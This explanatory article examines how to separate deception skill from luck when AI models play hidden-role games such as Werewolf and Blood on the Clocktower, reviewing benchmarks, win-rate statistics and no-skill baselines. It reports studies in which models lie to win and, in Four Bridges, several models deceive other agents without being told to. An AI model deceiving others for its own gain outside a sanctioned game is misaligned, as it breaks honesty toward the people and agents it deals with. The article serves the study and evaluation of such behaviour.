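# Separating deception skill from luck in multiplayer game evaluations of AI models

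## The claim that one model deceives better than another

In a hidden-role game, a minority of players secretly works against the majority, who must find them by talking and voting. The best-known examples are Mafia, Werewolf and, more recently, Blood on the Clocktower. AI companies and hobbyists now have language models play these games against one another and rank them by the results. The secret minority can hardly win without lying, so a model that keeps winning in that position looks like a good liar. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's and Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard partly as a way to probe a model's capacity for deception with nothing real at stake.

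Besides skill at deception, general competence, weak opponents and lucky role assignments also help a model win. A ranking based on correctly counted wins can therefore still place the wrong model first for deception.

### The games

Dmitry Davidoff created Mafia in 1986, while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. Werewolf is the same game with werewolves instead of gangsters. Each player receives a secret role. A few are mafia and know one another, while the rest are townspeople and know only their own role. At night the mafia secretly choose someone to kill. By day all the survivors argue about who the killers are and vote to eliminate a suspect. The town wins by eliminating all the mafia, and the mafia win when they equal the townspeople in number. In a seven-player game with two mafia that starts at night, the first kill leaves four townspeople, a mistaken vote leaves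 three, and the second kill leaves two, so the mafia win after one wrong vote. Many versions add special roles, such as a Seer who learns one player's role each night. The mafia or werewolves are the deceiver side and the town is the detector side, which Clocktower players call evil and good.

Steven Medway's Blood on the Clocktower (2022) keeps the night and day phases but complicates most of the other rules. Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard of AI models playing the game, explains in *How It Works* that every player has a unique role with its own ability, and that dead players go on talking and influencing the game. Some of what the good players learn is also false by design. For instance, the Fortune Teller picks two players each night and learns whether one of them is the Demon, the chief evil player, but one other player, the Red Herring, also registers as the Demon for the entire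 game. A drunk or poisoned player can get wrong information too. A good player who reports something untrue may therefore be honest, which makes the evil players' lies much harder to spot. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins if the Demon's nightly kills wear down the good side first.

### Clocktower Bench

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on API credits to build and run a benchmark based on this game. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ranks the models on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model make up the whole good team and copies of another make up the whole evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Patel translates that gap into Astra winning about 92% of the games between them.

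Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language summary on a company blog, reports that the schedule was a round robin (every model meets every other) with extra rounds for the newer models. The project's website offers 538 games for replay, with each player's full reasoning. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March, trails Astra by 580 points, which puts it about 150 below Opus 4.6. The description attached to Blanco's article presents Astra's 430-point lead over Claude as the answer to which AI lies best in 2026. Patel interprets the gap more broadly, as progress in "long-term coherence, multi-agent coordination, and strategic reasoning".

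Filling each team with copies of one model has a clear advantage, because no third model can win or lose the game for either side. But each model then conspires only with itself, so these games don't test whether Astra would lie equally well with an unfamiliar partner. Each game also yields only one result, however many copies take part.

The lying in these games can be elaborate. In one game that Patel describes, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. One of the Demon's minions had a power that worked whether or not he was alive, so he suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the good players executed the minion. Later the Undertaker, a good player who can learn the identity of someone the town has executed, truthfully announced that the dead player had been evil. From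 then on the good side trusted the Demon more than any other player, and evil won. This was clearly deception, but it also took planning, teamwork between copies of Astra, and a good side that underestimated the chance that evil players would sacrifice one of their own.

### Win rates, standard errors and Elo points

The simplest measure of performance is the win rate, the share of games that a model wins. Suppose a model wins 60 games out of 100. If the same models played another hundred, the count would probably come out a bit different, perhaps 56 or 63, because the roles would fall differently and the models' outputs are partly random. The standard error measures how far a win rate typically moves between repetitions like these. For a win rate p over n independent games, it is

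√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 60 wins in 100 games, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate, from roughly 50% to 70%. If someone repeated the 100 games many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true win rate.

AI leaderboards often rely on fewer games than that. An earlier version of Clocktower Radio's standings listed 31 matches for Opus 4.6, each with one game as good and one as evil. Opus won 42% of its evil games, with a standard error of about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 25% to 59%. The low end would place Opus among the weakest evil sides on that board, and the high end would put it in contention for third place.

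Elo points, familiar from chess, turn results against many different opponents into one number per player. Only the differences between ratings mean anything. If one model leads another by d points, its predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of zero gives 50%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, which is ten-to-one odds. For Astra's lead of 430, 10^(−1.075) is about 0.084, and 1/1.084 is 92%. So Patel's 92% is the same finding as the 430 points in different units, and it adds no further evidence. (By the same formula, the 150 points between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correspond to about 70%.)

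Ratings also have margins of error, and a round robin of 386 games can leave few games for each pairing. With ten models, for example, there would be 45 pairings and only eight or nine games for each. Much of the evidence about any two models would then come indirectly, from their results against shared opponents.

### One rating for two jobs

A single overall rating combines a model's wins as evil, which depend partly on lying, with its wins as good, which depend mostly on catching liars. The Game Arena leaderboard also gives each model one rating, and Kelly says that success on it involves playing both the truth-seeker and the deceiver.

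Two models that lie equally well can still differ in Elo rating if one is much better at catching liars. Suppose an evil team of either model wins 50% of its games against a good team of model B's, but only 10% against a good team of model A's. If A and B play each other, taking each side equally often, A wins 50% of its evil games and 90% of its good games, or 70% overall. That is a lead of nearly 150 Elo points.

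If evil won even more often against B, 94% of the time, A's overall win rate would be 92%, the same as Astra's against Opus 4.6. This probably doesn't fully explain Astra's result, because Opus 4.6 wins 66% of its games as good on Clocktower Radio, so it is not easy for every evil team to beat. Still, we can't tell from the 430-point lead alone how much of it comes from deception.

Blanco's results for the two sides suggest that a good part of the ranking may not reflect skill at deception. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic lies in the good role, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. When they play evil, the two companies' models are nearly even. These results compare companies, so Astra could still be a much better liar than Opus 4.6.

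Clocktower Radio publishes win rates as good and as evil for each of its 27 models, and two of them closely match the imagined case. In the May 2026 standings, Grok 4.1 Fast (in its reasoning mode) is 12th with a rating of 1561, and DeepSeek V3.2 is 25th with 1218. Both win 37% of their games as evil, but Grok wins 67% as good and DeepSeek 13%. The two may have faced somewhat different opponents, but that is unlikely to explain a 54-point gap. Someone who took the overall rating as a measure of deception would think Grok far ahead, but their win rates as evil don't support that.

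MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the overall leader, wins 83% of its games as good and 50% as evil. DeepSeek V4 Pro is only sixth overall but has the highest win rate as evil, at 63%. With a few dozen games per side, chance could easily produce a 13-point gap, so neither that gap nor MiMo's higher overall rank is enough to conclude which of the two deceives better.

One remedy is to rate the sides separately. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives each of seven models playing six-player Werewolf one Elo rating as wolf and another as villager. In Foaster's view, this separates manipulation from resistance to manipulation. It does remove the problem of the imaginary models A and B, but each rating is based on fewer games. The Decoder reports that every pair of models played ten games per role. A win rate near 50% over ten games has a standard error of about 16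 percentage points.

### Three questions for any such claim

Anyone who says that one model deceives better than another needs to establish whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, whether it is a difference in deception, and whether it holds against other opponents, with other prompts and in other games.

Clocktower Radio's past standings show why chance should be considered first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was in first place in the earlier standings, with a 74% win rate as evil over 34 games. By the May standings, its win rate had dropped to 62% and it had slipped to second. This drop could have happened without any change in Kimi, because 62% was within the 95% interval around the earlier figure, which ran from about 59% to 88%. Two new models had also joined the board, so its opponents may have become somewhat stronger. A model at the top of a table after a few dozen games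 is there because of both skill and luck, and some of the luck tends to disappear with more games.

Separate ratings for the good and evil sides only partly show whether one model deceives better than another. The evil rating shows how often a model wins as evil, whatever abilities produce the wins. An evil team can win because its lies were convincing, but also because it chose its night kills well or because the good players reached a wrong conclusion on their own.

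The two Clocktower leaderboards disagree about the order of two models. In Patel's games, Opus 4.6 rates about 150 points above GPT-5.4. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting is ahead, with 1681 ± 53 against 1617 ± 70 for Opus 4.6. Those margins overlap, so the order on Clocktower Radio could be luck, or it could come from the set-up. Clocktower Radio makes models compress the history of the game into a limited memory and show that they have considered several explanations of what is happening. Its developers found that the second requirement improved play significantly across models. A different prompt could therefore also help some models more than others and change their order.

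Opponents matter at least as much. In one of Foaster's games, the Seer exposed a werewolf played by xAI's Grok 4. The werewolf replied that it was the true Seer and that its accuser was the wolf. The remaining villager, a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, believed it and voted with the wolves to eliminate the real Seer. In another game, Grok 4 faced villagers played by Alibaba's Qwen3. They noticed on the first day that two players kept defending each other and voting together, eliminated one of them, and poisoned the other the following night. Grok 4 might have ranked near the top of a deception benchmark with only gpt-oss villagers and near the bottom of one with only Qwen3 villagers.

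## What deception skill means, and what else a win reflects

Deception skill is a model's ability to help its own side by causing false beliefs in other players, against a stated set of opponents. The definition includes the opponents because how well a model deceives depends on them, as Grok 4's two games show.

### An exact definition

Deception requires a false belief, but a true statement can produce one. In Patel's game, Astra's Demon accurately accused its own minion, which led the good players to believe falsely that the Demon was on their side. Similarly, a werewolf who shows the village that two villagers contradicted each other has only persuaded it of something true. If the village then concludes that one of the two must be a wolf, the werewolf has deceived it.

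The player must also have caused the false belief, since a town can convince itself to execute an innocent person without any help from the mafia. And the belief must help the player's side. Villagers who accuse innocent people in good faith also spread false beliefs, but they hurt their own team.

One formula can hold all of this. For a model m and a set of opponents O, deception skill is

D(m, O) = average of [ W(b_m) − W(b_0) ]

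b_m stands for the false beliefs the opponents hold after m has played the deceiver, and b_0 for the false beliefs the same opponents would hold if a reference player had taken m's place. W(b) is the deceiver side's chance of winning when the opponents hold beliefs b and everything else in the game, such as who is still alive, stays the same. The average is taken over many games. If D is 0.10, the model's deception raises its side's chance of winning by ten percentage points more than the reference player's would. Measuring D in full would require replaying every game with the reference player in m's place and the same opponents. None of the studies below does that, though several measure part of D.

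Definitions of deception vary. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as deceptive if it neither shares private information that the others need nor uses it to help them, so silence can count as deception. The paper contrasts this with a narrower definition that requires a statement contradicting the speaker's own beliefs, and with another that requires the speaker to intentionally and successfully create a false belief. The formula above also requires success, but not intention, because a language model's intentions are much harder to establish than its listeners' beliefs. An accidental falsehood might help in one game, but it won't help consistently over many games.

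Role strength, or how often a model wins in a given role, is broader than deception skill. Besides lies and night kills, it depends on abilities such as remembering who voted for whom and answering in the format that the game software expects. The Mini-Mafia benchmark statistically separates deceiver-side strength from detector-side strength, but each side's estimate can still mix these abilities together. Willingness to lie is also distinct from deception skill, since how often a model lies may not reflect how well it lies.

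### Three awkward cases

Suppose a mafioso says nothing all game, the town eliminates one innocent player after another, and the mafia win. The win alone doesn't show deception skill, because that depends on what would have happened with someone else in that seat. If a more talkative player would have attracted suspicion, staying silent maintained a useful false belief and counts as deception skill. If the town would have voted the same way regardless, D is zero and the win reflects the town's weakness.

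Suppose an opponent returns an illegal move and forfeits. The deceiver side wins, but nobody has formed a false belief, so D is again zero.

The third case is a successful lie in a game the liar loses. A werewolf claims to be the Seer and the whole village believes it, but then the werewolf's partner gives them both away in a careless message. The lie adds to D because it improved the werewolves' chances of winning, even though the game counts as a loss in the win rate. Over many games, lies like this ought to raise the win rate too. If a model's lies are widely believed but it doesn't win more often, they probably aren't producing the false beliefs that affect who wins.

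### Winning because other agents fail

Forfeits were very common at MindGames, a competition held at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) report in *MINDGAMES* that 76 teams submitted 944 agents, meaning language models together with their prompts, memory and other software. The agents played four games, but only Secret Mafia had hidden roles. Its six players are two mafia, two ordinary villagers, a Doctor who can protect someone at night, and a Detective who can investigate someone. The competition included 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, 5,332 of them on an open ladder. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and ran the other 882 games with 55 agents.

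On the open ladder, 77.9% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one player error, compared with 50.3% (444 of 882) in the final stage. The organisers counted 399 invalid moves and 45 attempts to protect a player who was already dead. The software ignored or silently corrected many errors, but a second error in a row was fatal and could end the game.

The three leading agents in the division for small models (up to 9 billion parameters) rarely made errors themselves, but they almost never played a game in which nobody else did:

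| Agent | Games | Games without any error | Games with an error of its own | Games with an opponent's error | Games ended by an opponent's fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 1 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 1 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 1 | 0 | 105 | 46 |

Opponents' fatal errors ended between 43% and 48% of these agents' games. Interrupted games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game, so many of them left hardly any time to deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues call this an error-survival confound, and they conclude that a high rank in Secret Mafia mostly showed that an agent kept working while others failed. As a rule of thumb for other leaderboards, they propose that a ranking reflects robustness to other agents' failures more than strategic skill if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the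 typical interrupted game stops before half its expected length.

The argument is convincing but indirect. It shows how often the leaders' opponents made errors, but with only one error-free game per leader, nobody could work out from the data how the ranking would look without the affected games. The leaders also encountered far more errors than the overall rate of 50.3% would suggest, and the organisers say a small group of agents produced an unusually large number of them. A similar ranking among more reliable agents might deserve more trust. The leading models of late 2026 presumably make far fewer illegal moves, but only published error rates can confirm that.

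The teams' own tests show how much general competence matters even when nobody forfeits. One team, Phoebus, split the work between an agent that assessed the situation and another that chose what to do. Using the same model, GPT-5-mini, this raised its win rate from 8.3% to 75% as village and from 25% to 62.5% as mafia. A leaderboard comparing the two versions as mafia would have shown a large gain in "deception" that came from better organisation. Tungsten found that its simplest agent often revealed its role in public messages when playing mafia, so it added a wrapper that keeps the agent's reasoning private and publishes only the intended message. This prevents accidental confessions, which will help the agent win as mafia however well or badly it lies.

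An agent's overall win rate also depends partly on how often it received the mafia role, because agents tended to win more often as mafia than in other roles. In RLGaming's tests of its entry in the unrestricted division, every version won 88–96% of its mafia games, while the win rate as a villager rose from 16% to 60%, so nearly all of the improvement was in detection.

The organisers offer later entrants a fixed set of four opponents that each forfeited between 0% and 9% of their own games, compared with 33% for one lower-ranked agent. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against them, and the results list both sides' errors alongside the wins. A claim about deception needs to state who the opponents were, and the fixed set makes this possible, although fooling four small models from 2025 doesn't prove that an agent could fool stronger ones.

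### Labelling each statement

Even with forfeits removed, a win rate doesn't show how a model won, so some researchers look at individual statements. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) is a Werewolf benchmark with eight agents: four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the truth, changed the subject or made something up. The other players record whether they think the statement was deceptive and rate their suspicion of the speaker from 0 to 1. Unlike a win rate, WOLF can therefore register a lie that failed, or one that worked even though the liar lost the game.

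The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The statement counts are less clear. The abstract gives 7,320 statements and says that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but the results section gives 324 statements, of which speakers labelled 69.4% deceptive. The results section also gives an average of 32.4 statements per game, so 324 statements would cover only ten games.

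The labels are a bigger problem. Ordinary villagers, who have no secret team to protect, labeled 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive (71%), compared with 76% for the werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers admitted to hedging and cautious omissions, but a label applied almost as often to villagers as to werewolves can't identify the better liar. The labels also distort the detection results, because the benchmark treats them as the truth. When listeners flagged a statement as deceptive, they matched the speaker's label about 72% of the time. Since roughly 70% of statements had that label, a listener who flagged everything would have done about as well.

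The suspicion scores are closer to the definition of deception skill because they record what listeners believe about a player. In WOLF, suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. But a separate table of final scores puts villagers' suspicion of werewolves at only 46%, below their suspicion of the Seer. WOLF is more useful as a design than as evidence about how well any model deceives, because these figures are so inconsistent.

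*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) used an outside judge instead of the players' own labels. It covers 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, in which crewmates carry out tasks on a map while hidden impostors kill them. Meta's Llama 3.2 played every seat, and Google's Gemini sorted the talk into types of deception. Gemini classed 91.2% as equivocation (vague or evasive language) and only 2.2% as outright falsehood. None of the types predicted which side won.

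This might mean that the impostors' evasions fooled nobody, or that fooled crewmates lost for other reasons. The labels don't show which is true, because they describe what a speaker said and not whether anyone believed it. They also may not identify deception well, even though Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances and gave the same answer in all three runs for 87.2% of the full set. The listed categories were falsification, concealment, equivocation and unusable output, with none for an honest remark, so a crewmate who truthfully said that he hadn't seen much could have been labeled as equivocating.

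### Measuring what listeners believe

A more direct approach is to ask listeners what they believe before and after a message. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, drawn from 200 seven-player Werewolf games played by language models. Forty open-weight model configurations, from 1 to 120 billion parameters, each took the position of a surviving player on the village side. Each model read the game so far and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely village) to +3 (surely wolf). It then read the message and reported how far its suspicion of each had moved, again from −3 to +3.

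A villager's direct accusation raised listeners' suspicion of the target by 0.98 on average. A wolf's raised it by 0.74, so listeners discounted wolves' accusations only a little. Accusing someone also lowered suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 for villagers and 0.34 for wolves. Milder expressions of suspicion had less effect on suspicion of the target, raising it by 0.49 when they came from a villager and 0.30 when they came from a wolf.

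The listener's existing trust in the accuser mattered most. When the listener trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 after a villager's message and 0.96 after a wolf's. When it distrusted a wolf, the message had much less effect, and for models with at least 30 billion parameters it backfired, lowering suspicion of the target by 0.12 and raising suspicion of the wolf by 0.47. A werewolf playing against such models would do better to earn trust before accusing anyone, which is how Astra's Demon won its game.

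Of these measures, this one comes closest to b_m in the formula. It still isn't a measure of false belief, because the averages group messages by the accuser's team, not the target's. Wolves sometimes accuse other wolves, and a listener who then becomes more suspicious of the target is correct. The shifts a model reports may also differ from how it would vote. Each model saw its earlier rating before reporting the change, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored its answer.

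The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had an easier task here than in the studies of deceptive statements. It only had to find the messages in which someone voiced suspicion or made an accusation, without deciding who was lying. It matched the human consensus on 144 of 150 items.

The study measures only how gullible the listeners are, and Yang and colleagues leave the study of speakers to future work. Comparing deceivers would require keeping the listeners fixed and changing who writes the messages. This test would measure how much a model's messages mislead others, but not whether the misled players went on to lose.

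### Finding the mafia from a transcript

Deception skill can also be judged by whether an outside observer can identify the deceiver. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 35 ten-player Mafia games with two mafia each, and compared them with 28 human games from an earlier collection. GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript with the roles removed and predicted which two players were mafia. The researchers interpreted lower accuracy as a sign of better deception.

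It named at least one mafioso correctly in 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, and both mafiosi in 8.1% and 12.6%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this setting. This method has an advantage over win rates because it compares AI models with people on the same task, which a leaderboard of models playing each other can't do.

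The evidence for the conclusion is thin, though. The paper reports no significance test. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the standard error of the 6.3-point difference would be about 7 points. They aren't independent, because the detector read each game once up to the end of each day. The 111 AI transcripts come from only 35 games. The human games were also slightly smaller on average, which makes lucky guesses more likely. Random guessing would find at least one mafioso 37.8% of the time in the AI games and 40.3% in the human games. Subtracting those baselines reduces the gap to less than 4 points. On day 4, with nine AI games and eight human games left, the detector did better on the AI games (78% versus 62.5%).

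The transcripts also differ in length, which has nothing to do with lying. AI messages averaged 110 words and human messages 6. A full AI game came to nearly 30,000 words, against about 430 for a human game. The researchers argue that length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because it improved as it read more days of play. But each extra day also adds votes and accusations, which could have helped the detector even if the length hurt it.

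The detector also relied on the other players' behavior. In one explanation, it cited the votes a suspect had received from several people. If GPT-4o's bystanders are worse than human bystanders at finding the mafia, their votes will give the detector worse clues, and GPT-4o's mafia will look more deceptive than they are. An overall win rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it also mixes the performance of the two sides.

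Another assumption is that everything a mafioso says is a lie. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a reader of transcripts picks up on, using 5,404 public statements from 150 twelve-player games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Five AI judges read single statements by ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers and guessed whether each speaker was a wolf or a villager. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

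Simpler text classifiers seemed to do much better, separating the whole wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. They were even more accurate, at 89.8%, when separating villagers from the good side's special roles, such as the seer and the witch. Those two groups are on the same side, so the classifiers must have picked up on how people in different roles talk. A reader who identifies the mafia from a transcript may be doing the same. Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true, and they say they are describing how roles speak, not verified lying.

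### Willingness and ability

All of these measures apply to models that are already playing the deceiver. Casey and colleagues designed their game, Four Bridges, to answer the separate question of whether a model would choose to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, two agents sharing one get a point each, and a larger group gets nothing. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. That agent is told that its knowledge is secret, and all the agents are asked to maximise their score, but none is told to deceive.

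Each of eight leading models was the informed agent in 49 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 always did. The two Claude models mostly suggested the death room to someone else. Grok mostly said nothing or went along with a plan that sent another agent there, which counts as deception under the broad definition but might not under a narrower one.

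These very different habits led to nearly the same results. The informed agent ended up alone in a food room in 91% of all runs, and this rate varied little between honest and deceptive behaviour. At least one other agent entered the death room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent named it openly, and in 95% of the rest. The scores alone would hardly distinguish the honest models from the dishonest ones. The game also provides little evidence about deception skill, because deceiving the others gained the informed agent almost nothing.

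Propensity also depends heavily on the situation. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. AI judges classified the behaviour here too. Three of them agreed on 346 of 392 runs, and human annotators who checked 24 runs agreed with the final label of honest, deceptive or mixed 91% of the time. Errors at that rate could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores but couldn't produce a gap between 6% and 100%.

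*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often models choose to deceive and how well they do it. Five players secretly choose to cooperate or defect at the start of each mission, and defectors score by sabotaging the mission without getting caught. The same rules apply across ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. In more than 1,000 games among 12 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected least often, about 5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, about 80%. Yet Claude was the most successful defector, so a ranking by how often models deceive would have put the most successful one last. Both models date from 2025, so these results are little evidence about current models.

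Claude's success rate, however, is based on few attempts. If it played the minimum of 30 games in each theme, with three missions per game, a 5% defection rate comes to about 50 defections. With nearly half of those succeeding, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten of the defections came from two themes, fantasy and a crime story that reverses the usual moral roles, whereas Gemini defected in every theme. The two success rates therefore come from different situations, and Claude may have defected mainly where it expected to do well. Because this method measures ability only when a model chooses to defect, ability is hardest to measure in the models that defect least often.

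Edited models provide further evidence that a model can be more willing to defect without being more skilled at the game. Olson and colleagues edited the internal weights of Gemma and DeepSeek models to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The edited models chose to defect much more often than the originals, but were generally worse at achieving their goals.

A model assigned the deceiver's role in Mafia or Werewolf can still decline to lie. Several MindGames teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when they played mafia. A low win rate in that role may reflect this reluctance, and a prompt that overcomes it could raise the win rate sharply without making the model more capable. To compare ability, an evaluator would have to tell every model explicitly that it may lie, then check the transcripts to confirm that it did.

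## Luck in hidden-role games and the win rate expected without skill

Chance decides some games, however willingly or well a model lies. How impressive a win rate is therefore depends on how often the deceiver side would win if no player had any skill, which in many set-ups is far more than half the time.

### Where chance enters

The first source of luck is that the software assigns roles at random, so a model may be the Seer in one game and an ordinary villager in the next. In games that mix several models, it may also get a careless partner.

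Speaking order matters because players who speak later have heard more of what the others said. Some versions start at a random seat and go round the table. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), models bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn, and ties were broken by a random draw that favoured players someone had just mentioned. Foaster relies less on chance. Players defending themselves speak first, followed by those attacking someone and then those offering a neutral analysis.

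Votes can also tie. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) ran Mafia games between people for *Putting the Con in Context* and settled ties by picking one of the tied players at random. Foaster's players elect a mayor before the first night to break ties, so ties are decided by a role players can compete for instead of by chance.

Luck also affects events during the game. Werewolves don't know which villager is the Seer, so killing the Seer on the first night is usually a lucky guess. The Doctor's first successful save is usually a lucky guess too. In Clocktower, luck also comes from the false information that drunk and poisoned players receive.

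The last source of luck is the model's own randomness. A language model normally picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same model may accuse a different player if it faces the same position again.

### Luck and unfairness

Luck is the variation in results when the same models replay the same match-up. Unfairness is an advantage that comes from a role, seat or name, regardless of which model holds it. Playing more games reduces the effect of luck on a win rate, but not the effect of unfairness. If wolves win 77% of games regardless of which models play them, a model that plays wolf more often than its rivals will have an inflated overall win rate even after ten thousand games.

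Designers can give an unfair advantage to every model equally often, for instance through mirrored games, in which two models play the same set-up and then swap sides. They can also assign it at random, which turns it into luck. Bailis and colleagues drew each game's eight names from a pool of 17. They also shuffled the list of players before every vote, because earlier work had found that models tend to pick the first or last option. The Mini-Mafia benchmark has measured how much names and speaking order can affect who wins.

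### The no-skill baseline

Take a game with one mafioso, four townspeople, no special roles and a vote before the first night. Suppose every vote eliminates a random player. The mafioso survives the first vote with probability 4/5 and kills a townsperson that night, which leaves three players. The mafioso then survives the second vote with probability 2/3. Only one townsperson remains, so the mafia have equalled the town in number and won. The no-skill baseline is

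4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 53%

A 55% win rate in a model's mafia games in this set-up is almost no evidence of skill. It is less than two percentage points above the baseline, and the standard error over 100 games is about five points. Even after 1,000 games, the standard error would be nearly as large as that difference.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, extended this calculation to any number of players. If w(n, m) is the mafia's chance of winning with n players, m of them mafia, and a vote coming next, then

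w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1)

The first term covers a vote that eliminates a townsperson and the second a vote that eliminates a mafioso. In both cases n falls by two, because a night kill follows. The chance is 0 when no mafia are left. Migdał sets it to 1 once the mafia outnumber the town, but many games give the mafia the win as soon as the numbers are equal. With four players and one mafioso, the baseline is 3/8 under Migdał's rule and 3/4 under the other.

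With a mafia win at equal numbers and no special roles, the recursion gives these baselines:

| Mafia | Townspeople | Game opens with | Mafia win rate with random eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Vote | 53% |
| 1 | 4 | Night kill | 75% |
| 2 | 5 | Night kill | 92% |
| 2 | 6 | Night kill | 77% |
| 2 | 7 | Night kill | 84% |
| 2 | 8 | Night kill | 70% |

The same 80% win rate as mafia would be above the baseline with six townspeople and well below it with five. Adding a townsperson can help the mafia, as it does here when the town grows from six to seven, because the town gets no extra vote before it loses and each vote is less likely to eliminate a mafioso. Migdał proved that the baseline keeps alternating in this way between odd and even numbers of players, however large the game.

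Some results that look like skilled deception are close to these baselines. RLGaming's agents in the MindGames competition won 88–96% of their mafia games in the team's own tests. With six players and two mafia, random eliminations would give the mafia a win rate of 87% if the game opens with a night kill, or 92% if it opens with a vote. The Doctor and Detective in that game would lower these rates somewhat, but most of the agents' success can be explained without deception.

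### How many mafia make an even game

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) found that in games of Mafia without detectives, the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the number of mafia is on the order of √R, where R is the number of players. In their simulations, the chances were even at about 0.643√R mafia. That is about six mafia in a game with 100 players, and about 64 in a game with 10,000, or less than 1% of the players.

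The square root appears because every night kill removes a townsperson, while a random vote rarely hits a mafioso. In Migdał's approximation, the expected number of mafia is proportional to the square root of the number of players left, so on average half the mafia remain when three quarters of the players are gone. A mafia that starts with about √R members will therefore be down to about one when only a few players are left, and either side could win from there.

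*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) showed that Braverman and colleagues' theorem was wrong as stated and, even when corrected, didn't imply their conclusion. Yao then proved bounds that do support the conclusion. For an even number of players n, Migdał's formula gives nearly the same mafia size for equal chances of winning, 0.63√n, though he warns that it may not hold when n is odd. Yao also proved a more general version that Braverman and colleagues had conjectured. If the town votes in only one round out of every three, for example, the mafia size that gives both sides equal chances grows with the cube root of the number of players.

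### A town that cannot be talked into anything

Braverman and colleagues proved that voting at random is the best a town without detectives can do against a mafia that plays equally well, although Ibraheem and colleagues describe these models as assuming random votes. In Braverman's procedure, every player picks a whole number, and all reveal their numbers at the same moment. The players add up the numbers, divide by the number of players left, and use the remainder to decide whom to eliminate. One honest random number is enough to make the result random, and the townspeople have enough votes to enforce it.

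Nothing the mafia say can change the outcome against such a town. A highly persuasive model and one that stays silent all game would both win at the baseline rate on average. Deception skill, D in the earlier formula, would be zero for every model, and a leaderboard with these opponents would rank models only by luck.

The town's guarantee has three premises:

- Players must reveal their numbers simultaneously, since a mafioso who went last could choose one that condemned a townsperson.
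- The townspeople must be in the majority and stick to the agreement.
- Nobody on the town's side can have information beyond their own role, because a town that did would be wasting it by voting at random.

The majority premise fails under the rules in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024), where the game continues when the two sides are equal in number. If the random draw then picks a wolf, the wolves can all vote for one villager and force a tie, which the software breaks at random. In a five-player game with two wolves that starts with a night kill, this raises the wolves' chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. Wolves can't do this in games that end at equal numbers.

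Braverman and colleagues also showed that the town can't do better than the baseline if the mafia behave exactly like townspeople until they have a majority. This half of the argument needs the stronger premise that nothing in the mafia's words or votes gives them away. Migdał points out that this is only true of a game without psychology. Language models often do give themselves away. In Bailis and colleagues' games, villagers played by Gemini 1.5 Pro grew suspicious of werewolves played by GPT-4 because the werewolves were so wordy and indirect.

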